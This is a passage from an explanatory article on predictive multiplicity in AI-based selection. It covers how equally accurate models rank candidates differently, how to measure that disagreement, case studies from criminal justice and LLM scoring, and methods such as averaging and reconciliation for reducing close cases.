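# Should AI-based selection draw lots among candidates it cannot tell apart?

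## How AI selection works and where it runs out of information

Universities, employers and research funders often have more suitable applicants than places, and many now use AI models to help sort applications. These models are computer programs that turn the facts on an application into a number, called a score, which usually estimates how likely a chosen outcome is for that applicant. Roughly half of admissions offices in higher education were already using AI tools by 2023, according to industry surveys cited in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026).

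Models that are equally accurate overall can rank the same people differently, so some applicants win or lose a place because of which model the institution happens to use. Several philosophers and computer scientists have proposed drawing lots among these applicants instead. Whether that is a good idea depends partly on ethics and partly on what a score is and how much information it is based on.

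### From application to decision

The developer of a selection model starts with past cases. In the usual set-up, as Dong, Garg and Dean (2026) describe it in *Capacity Constraints Make Admissions Processes Less Predictable*, each past applicant has a set of features (grades, courses and anything else the form records) and a label, which is 1 if the applicant got in and 0 otherwise. A training algorithm then searches a large family of formulas for one whose outputs are close to the labels across all past cases. Given a new applicant's features, that formula returns a number between 0 and 1.

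Someone has to choose the label a model is trained to predict, and that choice determines what its score means. The highly selective American university that Lee and colleagues studied used its own past admission decisions. The model's developers had no post-admission grades at application time, and thought grades would miss much of what the university wanted in a class anyway. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) instead considers a model that predicts each applicant's grade average. A high score from the first model means that the applicant resembles people the university used to admit, while a high predicted average means that the applicant will probably do well in courses. Neither quite measures merit, and the two models would probably rank the same applicants differently.

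Sorting the scores gives a ranking. The simplest way to turn it into decisions is a fixed threshold, such as accepting everybody above 0.5, but this ignores capacity and may admit two hundred people for fifty seats. Selective institutions therefore accept candidates from the top of the list until the places run out. With k places and n candidates, the selection rate is k/n and the cut-off is the score of the k-th person. Dong and colleagues stress that the cut-off therefore depends on who else applies. An applicant with a score of 0.71 can lose a place because one stronger application arrives, even though the applicant's own score hasn't changed.

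Suppose a department has eight applicants, A to H, for three places, a selection rate of 3/8. Its developers have built ten models, and the department uses one of them, though all ten were equally accurate on past applicants. That model gives its three highest scores to A, B and C, so they get the places. If some of the other nine models would have put another applicant in C's place, then C was selected at least partly because of the choice of model rather than C's application.

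### Why equally accurate models disagree

Accuracy is an average, so two equally accurate models can make mistakes about different people. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2020) gives a small example with 100 data points in four groups of 25. Two yes-or-no features describe each point, and the outcome is positive when exactly one of the two is present. The models are linear, meaning they add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. No linear model can classify all four groups correctly. The four best models each get a different group wrong, so each is 75% accurate. Any two of them disagree about 50 of the 100 points, and no point gets the same prediction from all four.

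Models that are about equally accurate overall can give the same person different predictions, which is called predictive multiplicity. When two yes-or-no predictions differ, one of them must be wrong, so the share of people on whom two models differ cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. In the miniature case, each model has an error rate of 25%, so the limit is 50%, and the models reach it exactly. Two weak models can therefore disagree about many more people than two strong ones can.

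The observation is older, and its best-known name comes from the statistician Leo Breiman. In *Statistical Modeling* (2001), he called it the Rashomon Effect, after the Kurosawa film in which four witnesses report the same facts but tell very different stories. His easiest example was the search for the best equation using five variables out of thirty. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and usually many of the resulting equations come within 1% of the lowest error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting values and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal error. When he removed a random 2 or 3% of the data and regrew a decision tree (a model that sorts cases by a series of questions), he could get a quite different tree with almost the same error on new cases.

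Breiman was concerned about explanation, because each of the equally accurate equations gives a different account of which variables matter. Marx and colleagues focused on the people who receive the predictions. The set of all models whose accuracy is within a stated margin of the best one is still called the Rashomon set.

Leaving out a few records can change an applicant's score because the score depends on similar past applicants, and an unusual applicant may have few of them. Suppose twelve past applicants had a similar profile and five succeeded, giving an estimate of about 42%. Without two of those successes, the estimate drops to 30%. For an applicant with thousands of close matches, the same omission makes no visible difference. Across the whole pool, some estimates improve and others get worse, so average accuracy hardly changes. But scores near the cut-off may be close together,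 and a shift of a few points there can move one applicant above it and another below it.

Experiments on artificial data in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun, 2023) fit this account. Conflicting scores were more common for outliers close to the dividing line, for data in which the two outcomes overlap, and for minority groups. In one illustration, two models make identical yes-or-no predictions and perform almost equally well, yet one gives a certain case a probability of 9.3% and the other 40%. The gap would not matter to a lender with a fixed threshold of 50%, but it could decide the result in a competition for places. Besides the training data, conflicting scores can come from developers' choices of features and model type, noise in past human decisions, and the random numbers with which training begins, according to *Allocation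 Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

Lee and colleagues measured the effect on 19,545 real applications. They built two models with the same method and features, one trained on the 2020–21 admissions cycle and the other on that cycle plus the year before. On a standard measure of ranking quality, the chance that a model scores a random admitted applicant above a random rejected one, the two reached 86.9% and 87.8%. The university rounded scores into deciles, ten groups of roughly equal size, and showed the deciles to admissions officers, who made the decisions. The two models put 73.2% of applicants in different deciles, and about a fifth of all applicants three or more deciles apart. Disagreement was greatest in the middle of the range and smallest at the ends.

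The 73% figure is a poor guide to what would happen at a cut-off. This university admitted 5.4% of applicants, so a move from the fifth decile to the sixth would not change any decisions, and the models agreed more at the top of the range. But the top decile held nearly twice as many people as the university admitted, and the decile figures don't show how far the two models agreed on the order within it. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) makes the general point, from criminal justice, that a very large number of equally accurate models may still give mostly the same predictions, so the number of models matters less than how far they overlap. A selector needs to know which candidates are borderline, meaning that some equally accurate models select them and others reject them. Researchers have devised several measures of disagreement for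 finding these candidates.

### Equal merit, missing evidence and no common scale

Candidates C and D may both be borderline without being equally good. In *Taming Chance*, a set of lectures on decisions by lot, Elster (1987) distinguished three situations in which a selector cannot tell two candidates apart.

Candidates may be tied because their merits are equal. Elster's examples are votes and point systems, where the totals can match. With models, such ties are rarer than they seem. A score with many decimal places seldom ties, and a coarse score such as a decile produces ties only by discarding information. Elster conceded in a footnote that finding out more could always break a tie between options.

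One candidate may also be better without the evidence showing which. Elster treated candidates as equal for practical purposes when screening them more finely would cost more than the gain from picking the best. Sometimes no amount of work on the existing records would help. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) reports that in a standard census dataset used for research on predicting income, 95% of people have recorded features that occur with both high and low incomes. No model can separate two people whose records are identical. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2025) uses intervals to express missing evidence. If one grant proposal plausibly deserves between 6 and 8 points and another between 7 and 9, the intervals overlap and the funder has too little evidence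 to rank them. The funder could rank them if the second proposal plausibly deserved between 8.5 and 9, because the intervals would no longer overlap.

The last possibility is that the candidates are good in different ways. One might be a gifted mathematician and the other a gifted violinist, and the committee cannot rank them even with full information about both. Elster asked how anyone would compare the social utility of a tax lawyer with that of a public defender. Philosophers call such options incommensurable. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Incommensurable Values*, Andersson and Hsieh (2025) set out the small improvement argument, the main argument that such cases exist. Suppose the committee finds neither candidate better, and the mathematician then wins another minor prize. If the two had been exactly equal, the prize would make the mathematician better. But if the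 committee still does not find the mathematician better, the two were not equal, even though neither was better.

Critics answer that a committee that merely lacked knowledge would be just as unmoved by the minor prize, so the argument may show only that the committee is ignorant. Others blame vagueness in the word "better". Ruth Chang accepts the argument and holds that the candidates stand in a further relation, which she calls being on a par. An admissions office need not settle this dispute, but it does need to know whether it lacks facts about the candidates or a scale for comparing them. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) distinguishes uncertainty, a problem about knowledge, from incommensurability, a problem about value. An interview or a work sample may supply missing facts, but the department still has to decide what it wants before it can weigh mathematics against music.

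Disagreement among models is mostly a sign of missing evidence. Ten models that all predict first-year grades will disagree about C and D when there isn't enough data to determine which of them would get the better grades. Comparing these models cannot reveal incommensurability, even if they all agree, because the choice of grades as the label has already put the mathematician and the violinist on one scale. To find it, an institution would have to compare models with different labels, or with different defensible weights on several goals.

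### The possible responses

An institution can keep the model's order for its borderline candidates, on the ground that a slightly higher score is still some evidence. It can also improve the model so that fewer candidates are borderline. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a paper on medicine, reports that higher-capacity models give conflicting predictions less often when the added capacity also makes them more accurate. A third option is to ask human judges to decide the close cases, and a fourth is to draw lots. Some defend lots because they save effort, and others because they are fair, following John Broome's theory that people can have claims to a good.

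An equal lottery gives everyone entered the same chance. A weighted lottery gives stronger candidates higher chances. Elster reports that West German medical schools used one in which an applicant's chance of admission was proportional to their points. A partial lottery accepts the strongest candidates, rejects the weakest and draws lots among the rest. Goldberg and colleagues credit the Swiss National Science Foundation with a version that uses intervals to decide who enters the draw.

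Each procedure gives every candidate a selection probability, which is their chance, before any draw, of being chosen. If the department follows the ranking from the model in use, that probability is 1 for A, B and C and 0 for the other five. An equal lottery among all eight would give everyone a probability of 3/8, including any applicant whom all ten models would reject.

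## Testing whether a model can separate two candidates

The department has to find out which candidates are borderline so that it can keep applicants whom every model would reject from entering the draw. The usual way is to build many models about as accurate as the one in use, run them all on the same applicants and record whom each would select.

### The procedure

The department needs some past applicants whose outcomes it knows and whom it has kept out of the training data. On these it measures the error of its best model, which is normally the one in use. It then fixes the accuracy margin, written ε. With h₀ for the best model and err(h) for the share of people whom a model h gets wrong, the set of equally accurate models is:

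R(ε) = { h : err(h) ≤ err(h₀) + ε }

ε has no standard value, and according to *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026), the choice depends on the application. Marx and colleagues offer the useful rule that the margin should be wide enough for the set to probably include whichever model will do best on future cases. Suppose the best model is correct for 80% of 1,000 held-back applicants. The 95% confidence interval for its accuracy extends about 2.5 points either side, so the department would have little reason to rule out a rival model that scored 79%.

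The next step is to produce the rival models. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, use the bootstrap. They build a new training set by drawing records at random from the old one, putting each record back after drawing it, so some appear several times and others not at all. They then train a model on the new set and repeat the process, typically 101 times. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) takes models from randomised training runs and keeps those that meet a standard of accuracy. A department that uses the bootstrap needs to add this accuracy check, because Cooper and colleagues keep every model they train.

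Either way, the department gets only a sample of the set. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) explains that finding every member is computationally infeasible for something as large as a neural network. A sample may include no model that would select a particular candidate, even if some models in the full set would. If 5% of all equally accurate models would select the candidate, the chance of missing all of them is 60% with ten randomly sampled models and less than 1% with a hundred.

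Simple linear models allow an exact search. For each person, Marx and colleagues use a solver to find the most accurate linear model that reverses that person's prediction. If that model's error is within the margin, the prediction depends on the choice of model. In *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023) adapt the search to competitions for a fixed number of places. Their program calculates the best and worst rank that any model in the set could give each person. This range resembles the rank intervals some research funders use.

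Finally, every model ranks the same pool of current applicants and selects its top k, with k the same for all models. Otherwise, the comparison would mix up disagreement about which applicants to accept with disagreement about how many to accept.

### Ten models and eight candidates

The department's ten models, each choosing three of the eight applicants, gave these results:

| Candidate | Models that put the candidate in the top three | Selected by the model in use | Result of the test |
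|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | yes | selected by all |
| B | 9 | yes | borderline |
| C | 4 | yes | borderline |
| D | 3 | no | borderline |
| E | 3 | no | borderline |
| F | 1 | no | borderline |
| G | 0 | no | rejected by all |
| H | 0 | no | rejected by all |

C has a place because the department happens to use one of the four models that select C. The other six are just as accurate and would have rejected C. C is selected by only one more model than D or E, and a new sample of ten models could easily reverse that order.

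B, C and F are all borderline by this definition, although nine of the ten models select B and nine reject F. It is therefore worth keeping the counts alongside the list of borderline candidates. The counts should also come from a larger sample of models. Using ten makes the example easy to follow, but it cannot show that no equally accurate model would select G.

### Four measures of disagreement

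Marx and colleagues proposed two measures for models that make yes-or-no predictions. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction at least one equally accurate model would change. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if the institution replaced its model with a single rival. With n people, xᵢ for the recorded features of person i, and # for "the number of":

ambiguity = (1/n) × #{ i : h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ) for some h in R(ε) }

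discrepancy = the maximum, over all h in R(ε), of (1/n) × #{ i : h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ) }

In the miniature case with four models, ambiguity was 100% and discrepancy 50%. The gap can be much wider. Watson-Daniels and colleagues studied probability scores and counted a prediction as changed when it moved by at least 20 percentage points. On a sleep apnoea dataset, with a margin of 1%, ambiguity was 95.8% and discrepancy 1.2%. Almost everyone's score changed that much under at least one rival model, but no single rival changed the scores of more than about one person in eighty by that much.

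Ordinary ambiguity misleads when the number of places is fixed, because a rival model can change many predictions just by accepting more people, without changing their ranking. *Multi-Target Multiplicity* therefore counts the people who can move into or out of the top k. In the department, that is five of the eight applicants (B to F), or 63%. The paper also gives the share of selected people who could lose their places, here two of the three. This second figure is often more informative in a very selective competition, where most applicants are certain to be rejected and including them lowers the first figure.

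The table doesn't give enough information to determine the department's discrepancy, which is the largest number of outcomes that switching to a rival model would change. Because the number of places is fixed, each newly selected candidate displaces another, so outcomes change in pairs. The one model that leaves out B must take two candidates from C, D, E and F. If it takes D and E, switching to it would change four of the eight outcomes. If it takes C and one other, no rival would change more than two. An office about to update its model should want to know the discrepancy, since it limits how many results the update could alter.

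Watson-Daniels and colleagues also defined a measure for individual scores. A person's viable prediction range runs from the lowest to the highest score that any equally accurate model gives them:

V(xᵢ) = [ min h(xᵢ), max h(xᵢ) ], over all h in R(ε)

A score range is easy to explain to an applicant, but it shows little about how candidates rank against each other. Suppose C's scores run from 0.60 to 0.70 and D's from 0.58 to 0.68. The ranges mostly overlap, yet D may score exactly 0.02 below C in every model, because some models score everyone higher than others do. Two candidates with narrow ranges, however, may change places often from one model to another. To learn whether the models agree on the order, the department has to compare the candidates within each model.

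The last measure, self-consistency, comes from Cooper and colleagues. It is the probability that two models, trained by the same process on different samples of data, make the same decision about a person. If B₁ of B models say yes and B₀ say no, the estimate is:

self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

With many models, self-consistency runs from about 0.5, for an even split, to 1, for unanimity. In the department, A, G and H score 1, D and E score 0.53, and C scores 0.47. B and F both score 0.80, because the formula measures how much the models agree, regardless of which way they decide. It also doesn't measure accuracy. Cooper and colleagues point out that models can be perfectly self-consistent about a person and all be wrong.

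Average self-consistency can be misleading when places are scarce. If two models each choose five people from the same 100 applicants and their choices don't overlap, they disagree about ten applicants and agree in rejecting the other 90. Their agreement is 90%, even though they have no successful candidate in common.

### What studies of reoffending found

Marx and colleagues made the early measurements on eight American datasets about criminal defendants and released prisoners. Their linear models predicted rearrest or failure to appear in court, and the best ones misclassified 31% to 38% of the people they were trained on. With a margin of one percentage point, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53% across the datasets. The best-known dataset covers people assessed with COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American courts. For rearrest on any charge, its ambiguity was 44% and its discrepancy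 17%.

In the COMPAS data, 72.9% of African Americans received conflicting predictions for rearrest on a violent charge, compared with 37.2% of white people. But when Watson-Daniels and colleagues looked at scores for rearrest, ambiguity was 39% for African Americans, 49% for white people and 98% for Hispanic people. An institution cannot infer from either result which of its own applicants the choice of model will affect most, so it has to break down its own list of borderline candidates by group.

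Ashwin Singh and Carlos Castillo reported milder results in June 2026, in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*. They studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate the risk that an inmate will reoffend. With researchers at the Catalan Department of Justice, they wrote a program that labeled 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019 using the legal definition of recidivism, which is a new crime within five years of release that leads back to prison. They trained their models on earlier releases and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019, 29% of whom reoffended.

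The models were scoring systems that add up whole-number points for 43 facts about an inmate. The researchers required that an adverse fact could never lower the risk score, so that progress in rehabilitation could never raise it. They searched from ten different starting solutions and found 78 models that were within a one-point margin and had similar error rates across age, sex and nationality groups.

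Two models drawn at random from the 78 made the same prediction for 91% of people in the test year, and all 78 made the same prediction for nearly 70%. The models differed mostly on people close to the dividing line. The points they gave to the same fact varied a good deal, so they were not near-copies of one another.

To judge whether 91% is high, Singh and Castillo worked out how low agreement could possibly be. If r out of K models are wrong about a person, then r(K − r) pairs of models disagree about that person. Total disagreement is greatest when the errors fall as evenly as possible across people. Take ten models, each wrong about 30% of people. In the worst case exactly three are wrong about each person, so 3 × 7 = 21 of the 45 pairs disagree and average agreement is only 53%. If all ten are wrong about the same 30%, agreement is perfect. In general, with μ for the average number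 of models that are wrong about a person and δ for the fractional part of μ:

average agreement ≥ 1 − [ μ(K − μ) − δ(1 − δ) ] / [ K(K − 1)/2 ]

For 78 models with a 30% error rate, this gives a minimum agreement of about 57%. Real agreement was far higher because the models' errors largely overlapped. This would be expected if some people don't behave as their records suggest. Almost any sensible model will be wrong about an inmate who has every recorded sign of low risk but goes on to reoffend. Singh and Castillo suggest that their extra requirements may also have raised agreement by excluding models that earlier studies would have allowed.

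The contrast with the earlier work depends partly on which measures are compared. Nearly 70% of people got a unanimous prediction, so slightly over 30% did not. That second share is the same as ambiguity when the reference model is one of the 78, and it falls well within the 4% to 53% that Marx and colleagues found. It is also a minimum, because Singh and Castillo sampled models and did not search for one that would reverse each person's result. They say it remains an open question whether such a model exists for a given individual.

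Self-consistency does differ between datasets. Cooper and colleagues trained 101 models on resampled COMPAS data and found that about half of the people had a self-consistency below 0.7. For nearly a quarter it was close to 0.5, so the prediction was effectively a coin toss. On a standard income dataset, most people were above 0.9. An admissions office can't assume that it resembles Catalonia rather than COMPAS. An average of 91% would in any case be weak reassurance for an office that accepts 5% of its applicants.

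Singh and Castillo also tried resolving the disagreement by giving each inmate the lowest risk score that any of the 78 models produced. This rule was right about 71.2% of people in the test year, compared with an average of 64.6% for the single models from which the search began. Most people do not reoffend, so resolving doubt in their favour is usually correct. But the rule missed 31.1% of those who did reoffend, up from 17.0%. A selector with a fixed number of places cannot copy it, because too many candidates may qualify. In the department's case, six applicants get a favourable result from at least one model, and there are only three places.

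### Language models as scorers

*Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) describes how employers have also begun to assess CVs with general-purpose language models, which produce text in response to written instructions and were not built for hiring. An employer that uses one has no training set to resample, but it can still run the test by varying the wording of the instructions, the version of the model, the order of the applications, and the number of times it asks. Each combination counts as one model, provided it does about as well as the others on past applicants with known outcomes.

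Running a model again on the same candidates reveals little about whether it can tell them apart. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested twelve language models as essay markers and measured reliability on a scale where 1 means that repeated runs would give the same results. Nine of the markers reached 0.80 with one run, and the other three needed two. Their consistency depended heavily on temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. The chosen temperature accounted for between 38% and 100% of the variation between runs, and at a temperature of zero one marker gave identical scores every time. But each marker's scores were biased in its own direction, so repeating the run gave a more precise estimate of a biased score.

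If a marker lowers every score by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) makes the related point that models may rank answers similarly while differing in severity. Harshness matters when the institution accepts everyone above a fixed score, or when different models mark different applicants.

*LLMs Can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) tested how rewording and other changes affected the scores OpenAI's GPT-4o gave to essays that graduate students had written in English as a second language. Changing one condition at a time, the researchers removed background information from the instructions, left out the essays' reference lists, asked for a comment before the score, raised the temperature, or switched to a version three months older. Agreement with the original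 scores was at least 0.81 and mostly above 0.9. But the measure counts scores one point apart as agreeing. On a coarse scale, many applicants may be within a point of the cut-off, so a one-point change could decide who gets in.

Rank correlation, the usual statistic for comparing two orders, has the same weakness. It equals 1 when the orders are identical and is near 0 when they are unrelated. If two runs rank the department's eight applicants identically except that C and D swap third and fourth place, the correlation is 0.976, even though one of the three places goes to a different applicant.

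Commercial hiring tools have shown less trivial instability. Webster cites an audit by Rhea and colleagues of Humantic AI and Crystal, two products that predict an applicant's personality. Their output changed substantially with features irrelevant to the job, such as the CV's file format. The auditors checked separately whether a repeated measurement gave the same score and whether it kept candidates in the same order, which is what counts in a competition.

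Studies of research proposals mostly compare models with human experts, so they measure accuracy more than stability. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) submitted every proposal to each model five times and averaged the scores, because earlier work had found that this brings them closer to human judgements. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025) studied laboratories where outside scientists apply for equipment time. It had a model compare every pair of proposals in a round and built a ranking from the wins and losses. The correlation with the human ranking varied from 0.2 to 0.8.

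Human reviewers also disagree with one another, so a correlation of 0.2 does not by itself show that the model is at fault. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026), agreement averaged 0.242 between individual human reviewers and 0.381 between members of the deciding panels. The study of laboratories also found no statistical difference between the human and model rankings in how well they identified proposals that later led to publications. The two rankings predict about equally well but put different proposals on top, which is another case of predictive multiplicity, except that one ranking comes from a human committee instead of a model.

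### How the test can mislead

Whoever sets the margin has considerable control over the result. A very small ε leaves few rivals and few borderline candidates, which suits an institution that wants to defend its ranking. A large ε can make nearly every candidate borderline. Marx and colleagues recommend calculating ambiguity and discrepancy for every possible margin and plotting them, so that readers can see whether a small change in ε would alter either measure much. The department should also choose its margin before it learns which applicants a wider or narrower one would help.

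Accuracy can also be defined in different ways. Watson-Daniels and colleagues found that ambiguity and discrepancy varied considerably with the performance measure used to decide which models were nearly as good as the best. Plain accuracy can be a poor measure. It would rate the existing RisCanvi tool as equal to the lowest-risk rule, because both were right about 71.5% of people in the test year. But the existing tool predicted that almost nobody would reoffend, and it missed 84.3% of those who did. A department with three places cares about the top of the list, so it should compare models by how many of their top-ranked past applicants went on to succeed.

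Models that are too similar will agree simply because they are similar. Marx and colleagues showed this by building 1,100 models for the COMPAS data with a common software package, varying only the strength of two settings that keep a model simple. Ambiguity was 10% and discrepancy 7% in this pool, compared with 44% and 17% in their exact search. A convenient pool can therefore be used to identify some borderline candidates, but not to rule out others. Relying on twenty runs of one language model at zero temperature is an extreme case of the same problem.

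In *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination*, Ali, Lahoti and Gummadi (2021) separate errors that more data or a better model could remove from errors caused by noise in the outcome. They add that disagreement between models reveals the first kind only if the models are flexible enough for the data. If the true pattern is curved, a pool of straight-line models may all make the same wrong prediction about an applicant, which a more flexible model would correct.

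The test also doesn't account for noise in the outcome. Suppose again that D scores exactly 0.02 below C in all ten models. The test then shows no disagreement between the models, even though each puts the two candidates' chances of success only two percentage points apart. For pairs near the cut-off, the department should therefore consider the size of the difference as well as its direction, and decide how small a difference it is willing to act on.

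Agreement is also worthless if the models cannot assess candidates. Webster audited eight CV-screening AI platforms, giving them applications that did not match the advertised role. Several platforms that had appeared relatively free of racial and gender bias failed to distinguish relevant from irrelevant experience, and looked neutral because they barely told candidates apart. A selector can guard against this by including a few plainly unsuitable applications in the test and checking that they rank last.

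Even accurate models may all be predicting the wrong thing. *Multi-Target Multiplicity* re-examined an American hospital programme that offered extra care to the 3% of patients with the highest predicted medical costs. Black patients tend to incur lower costs than equally ill white patients, so a model that predicts cost ranks them too low, and a second accurate model of cost will do the same. When Watson-Daniels and colleagues varied the model but kept one target, ambiguity levelled off at just over 2% for total cost and just over 1% for the number of chronic illnesses. When they varied the weights on total cost, avoidable cost and chronic illness, ambiguity rose to nearly 5%. With places for the top 10%, more than half of those selected stayed the same under any weighting.

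The department can run the same check. If it would be equally willing to select for first-year grades or degree completion, it should build a model to predict each and see which candidates change position in the ranking.

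## Reducing the number of close cases first

The department's test left five borderline candidates, B to F, for two places. Drawing lots among them now may be premature, because disagreement between equally accurate models could be a defect that the department can repair. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) supports this view with a proof that when two models disagree substantially about many people, data on outcomes will show that at least one of them is wrong and how to correct it.

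No repair removes every close case. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) cites a proof by Paes and colleagues that multiplicity is inevitable with finite data. The department should therefore expect a repair to leave a smaller borderline group, and it still has to ask whether the repair determines who gets the last place.

### More information and better models

More records of past applicants make each estimate more precise. If five of twelve similar past applicants succeeded, the estimate of 42% has a standard error of about 14 percentage points. With 1,200 similar applicants, the standard error would be about 1.4 points. If C and D have identical records, however, only new facts about them, perhaps from interviews, can tell them apart. Collecting such facts is expensive, so it makes sense to do it only for the five borderline candidates.

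An interview mark does not help the model unless the department also has interview marks for past applicants and knows how well those applicants did. Without such records, someone has to guess how much weight to give the interview, and that guess may decide who gets the last place.

Researchers disagree about whether more capable models reduce the number of close cases. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) argue in *Model Multiplicity* that greater accuracy can increase disagreement between models. They accept that models must converge as their errors approach the lowest possible level, but real models are usually far from that level, and a flexible model is more sensitive to chance differences in training. In their illustration, a straight dividing line classifies about 75% of cases correctly and a winding one 92%. Small changes in training can shift the winding line in many more places, so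 more people could get a different result.

*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* tested the idea on five datasets of medical images. The researchers trained two versions of a neural network, one with 5.3 million adjustable numbers and the other with 19.5 million, 50 times each on every dataset. On retinal scans, the larger version raised accuracy from 86.7% to 91.1%, and the share of scans on which all 50 models agreed rose by 9.9 percentage points. On chest X-rays, accuracy did not improve and agreement hardly changed. These results are compatible with Black and colleagues' warning about capacity that mostly adds sensitivity.

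Improving the models also creates some new close cases. On breast ultrasounds, the share of images with unanimous predictions rose by 12.8 points, but 30.8% of images changed status, so about 22% gained unanimous predictions and 9% lost them. An applicant whom all the old models accepted could be borderline under the better ones.

### Averaging many models

Averaging is the simplest way to stop the result from depending on a single model. The department trains, say, 100 models on resampled data and has each score every applicant. It then averages each applicant's scores and accepts the three applicants with the highest averages.

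This has an exact guarantee. For one applicant, let s stand for the score from each model, s̄ for the average score and y for the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). Then:

(s̄ − y)² = average of (s − y)² − average of (s − s̄)²

The last term is never negative, so the averaged score's squared error is at most the average squared error of the separate models, and it is lower whenever the models disagree. If two models give 0.70 and 0.50 to an applicant who succeeds, their squared errors are 0.09 and 0.25, which average 0.17. The averaged score of 0.60 has a squared error of 0.16. The averaged score is not guaranteed to beat the best single model.

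An averaged ranking is also more stable. Suppose C's lead over D averages 0.015 across a very large number of models, with a standard deviation of 0.06 from model to model. The mean lead across 100 models then has a standard error of 0.006, so about 99% of 100-model averages would put C ahead.

It is still uncertain whether C is stronger, because all the models learn from the same past applicants and any accident in those records also affects the average. Suppose a different set of past applicants would typically move the averaged difference by 0.05. C's lead of 0.015 is well within that error. Assuming normally distributed errors, as is usual, and no other information, the chance that C is stronger is only about 62%. Training more models shrinks the 0.006 towards zero but does not reduce the 0.05. The department would choose C nearly every time, on evidence not much better than a coin toss.

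### Reconciling two models

Roth and colleagues correct the models instead of averaging them. Their procedure, called Reconcile, needs fresh records of past applicants that neither model used in training. The institution chooses a gap g, above which two scores count as different, and a share α of people on whom it will tolerate such differences. It then takes these steps:

1. Find everyone whose two scores differ by more than g. If they make up less than α of the records, stop.
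2. Split them into those whom the first model scores higher and those whom the second model scores higher.
3. In each group, compare the share of people who actually succeeded with each model's average score.
4. Pick the model and group with the most serious error (the size of the group times the square of the error), and shift that model's scores for the whole group by the amount of the error.
5. Go back to the first step.

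Suppose two models differ by more than 0.10 on 200 of 1,000 fresh records. For 120 of the 200, the first model gives the higher score, averaging 0.60 against 0.40. If 54 of the 120 (45%) succeeded, the first model's average is 15 points too high and the second's is 5 points too low. Unless either model has a more serious error on the other 80 people, the procedure subtracts 0.15 from the first model's scores for all 120. The two averages are then five points apart.

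Each correction lowers the corrected model's squared error by at least αg²/16. Since the error cannot fall below zero, the process must end, leaving two models whose predictions are within g of each other for all but a share α of people. In *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) implemented the process for the first time and tested it on five standard datasets, including COMPAS. It converged quickly and left the models' predictions almost identical.

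They also extended the method to larger collections of models by reconciling them one after another. This can correct an error that most of the models share, whereas averaging leaves most of it in place. Suppose nine models give a minority group an average score of 0.40, a tenth gives it 0.60, and 60% of the group succeed. Averaging produces 0.42. Reconciliation checks the disagreement against outcomes and moves the nine models towards the tenth, if the group is large enough to measure.

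According to Roth and colleagues, the guarantee needs on the order of 1/(α³g²) fresh records, ignoring constants and logarithms. That is 800,000 records when α is 5% and g is 0.10. The experiments suggest that fewer may be enough in practice, but a department with a few thousand past applicants could not rely on the proof.

Roth and colleagues also stress that their method guarantees agreement, not truth. No one can tell from records of only dates and rainfall whether every day had a 50% chance of rain or somebody fixed the rainy days in advance. Similarly, two reconciled models may both give C and D a 50% chance of success even though unrecorded facts already determined that one would succeed and the other would fail.

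Agreement on scores does not guarantee agreement on decisions, and reconciling scores can make decisions worse. *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making* (Du, Ngo and Wu, 2024) gives an example with two equally common kinds of people. The first kind always has outcome 0 and the second always has outcome 1. In one version, the first model scores them 0.45 and 0.35, and the second model scores them 0.55 and 0.45. Because half of all people have outcome 1, Reconcile raises the first model's scores by 0.10, which makes the two models identical and lowers the first model's squared error. With a threshold of 0.50, the first model originally rejected everyone and was right about half of them. After the change, it accepts the first kind and rejects the second, so it is wrong about everyone. Du and colleagues add a further correction that checks the scores separately for each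 decision they would lead to.

In a competition for a fixed number of places, that correction would also have to address the order of the candidates. Both models in this example ranked the wrong kind of person first, before and after the repair. Reconciled models can still disagree about who comes first. If one gives C 0.64 and D 0.62 and the other gives the reverse, they agree to within 0.10 but award the last place to different people. The tolerated share α is also a problem, because if the models still disagree about 5% of applicants to a university that accepts 5%, those could be everyone it admits.

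### Abstaining from the close cases

A model, or a group of models, can also give no answer when the evidence is weak. The medical study tested this with 1,000 models, 50 for each combination of five datasets and four network designs. The datasets were abdominal CT scans, blood cell images, breast ultrasounds, retinal scans and chest X-rays, with test sets of 156 to 8,825 images. The 50 models in each group differed only in the random starting values of their last layer. Even so, the models did not all agree on 1.2% of the blood cell images with one design, and on half of the breast ultrasounds with another.

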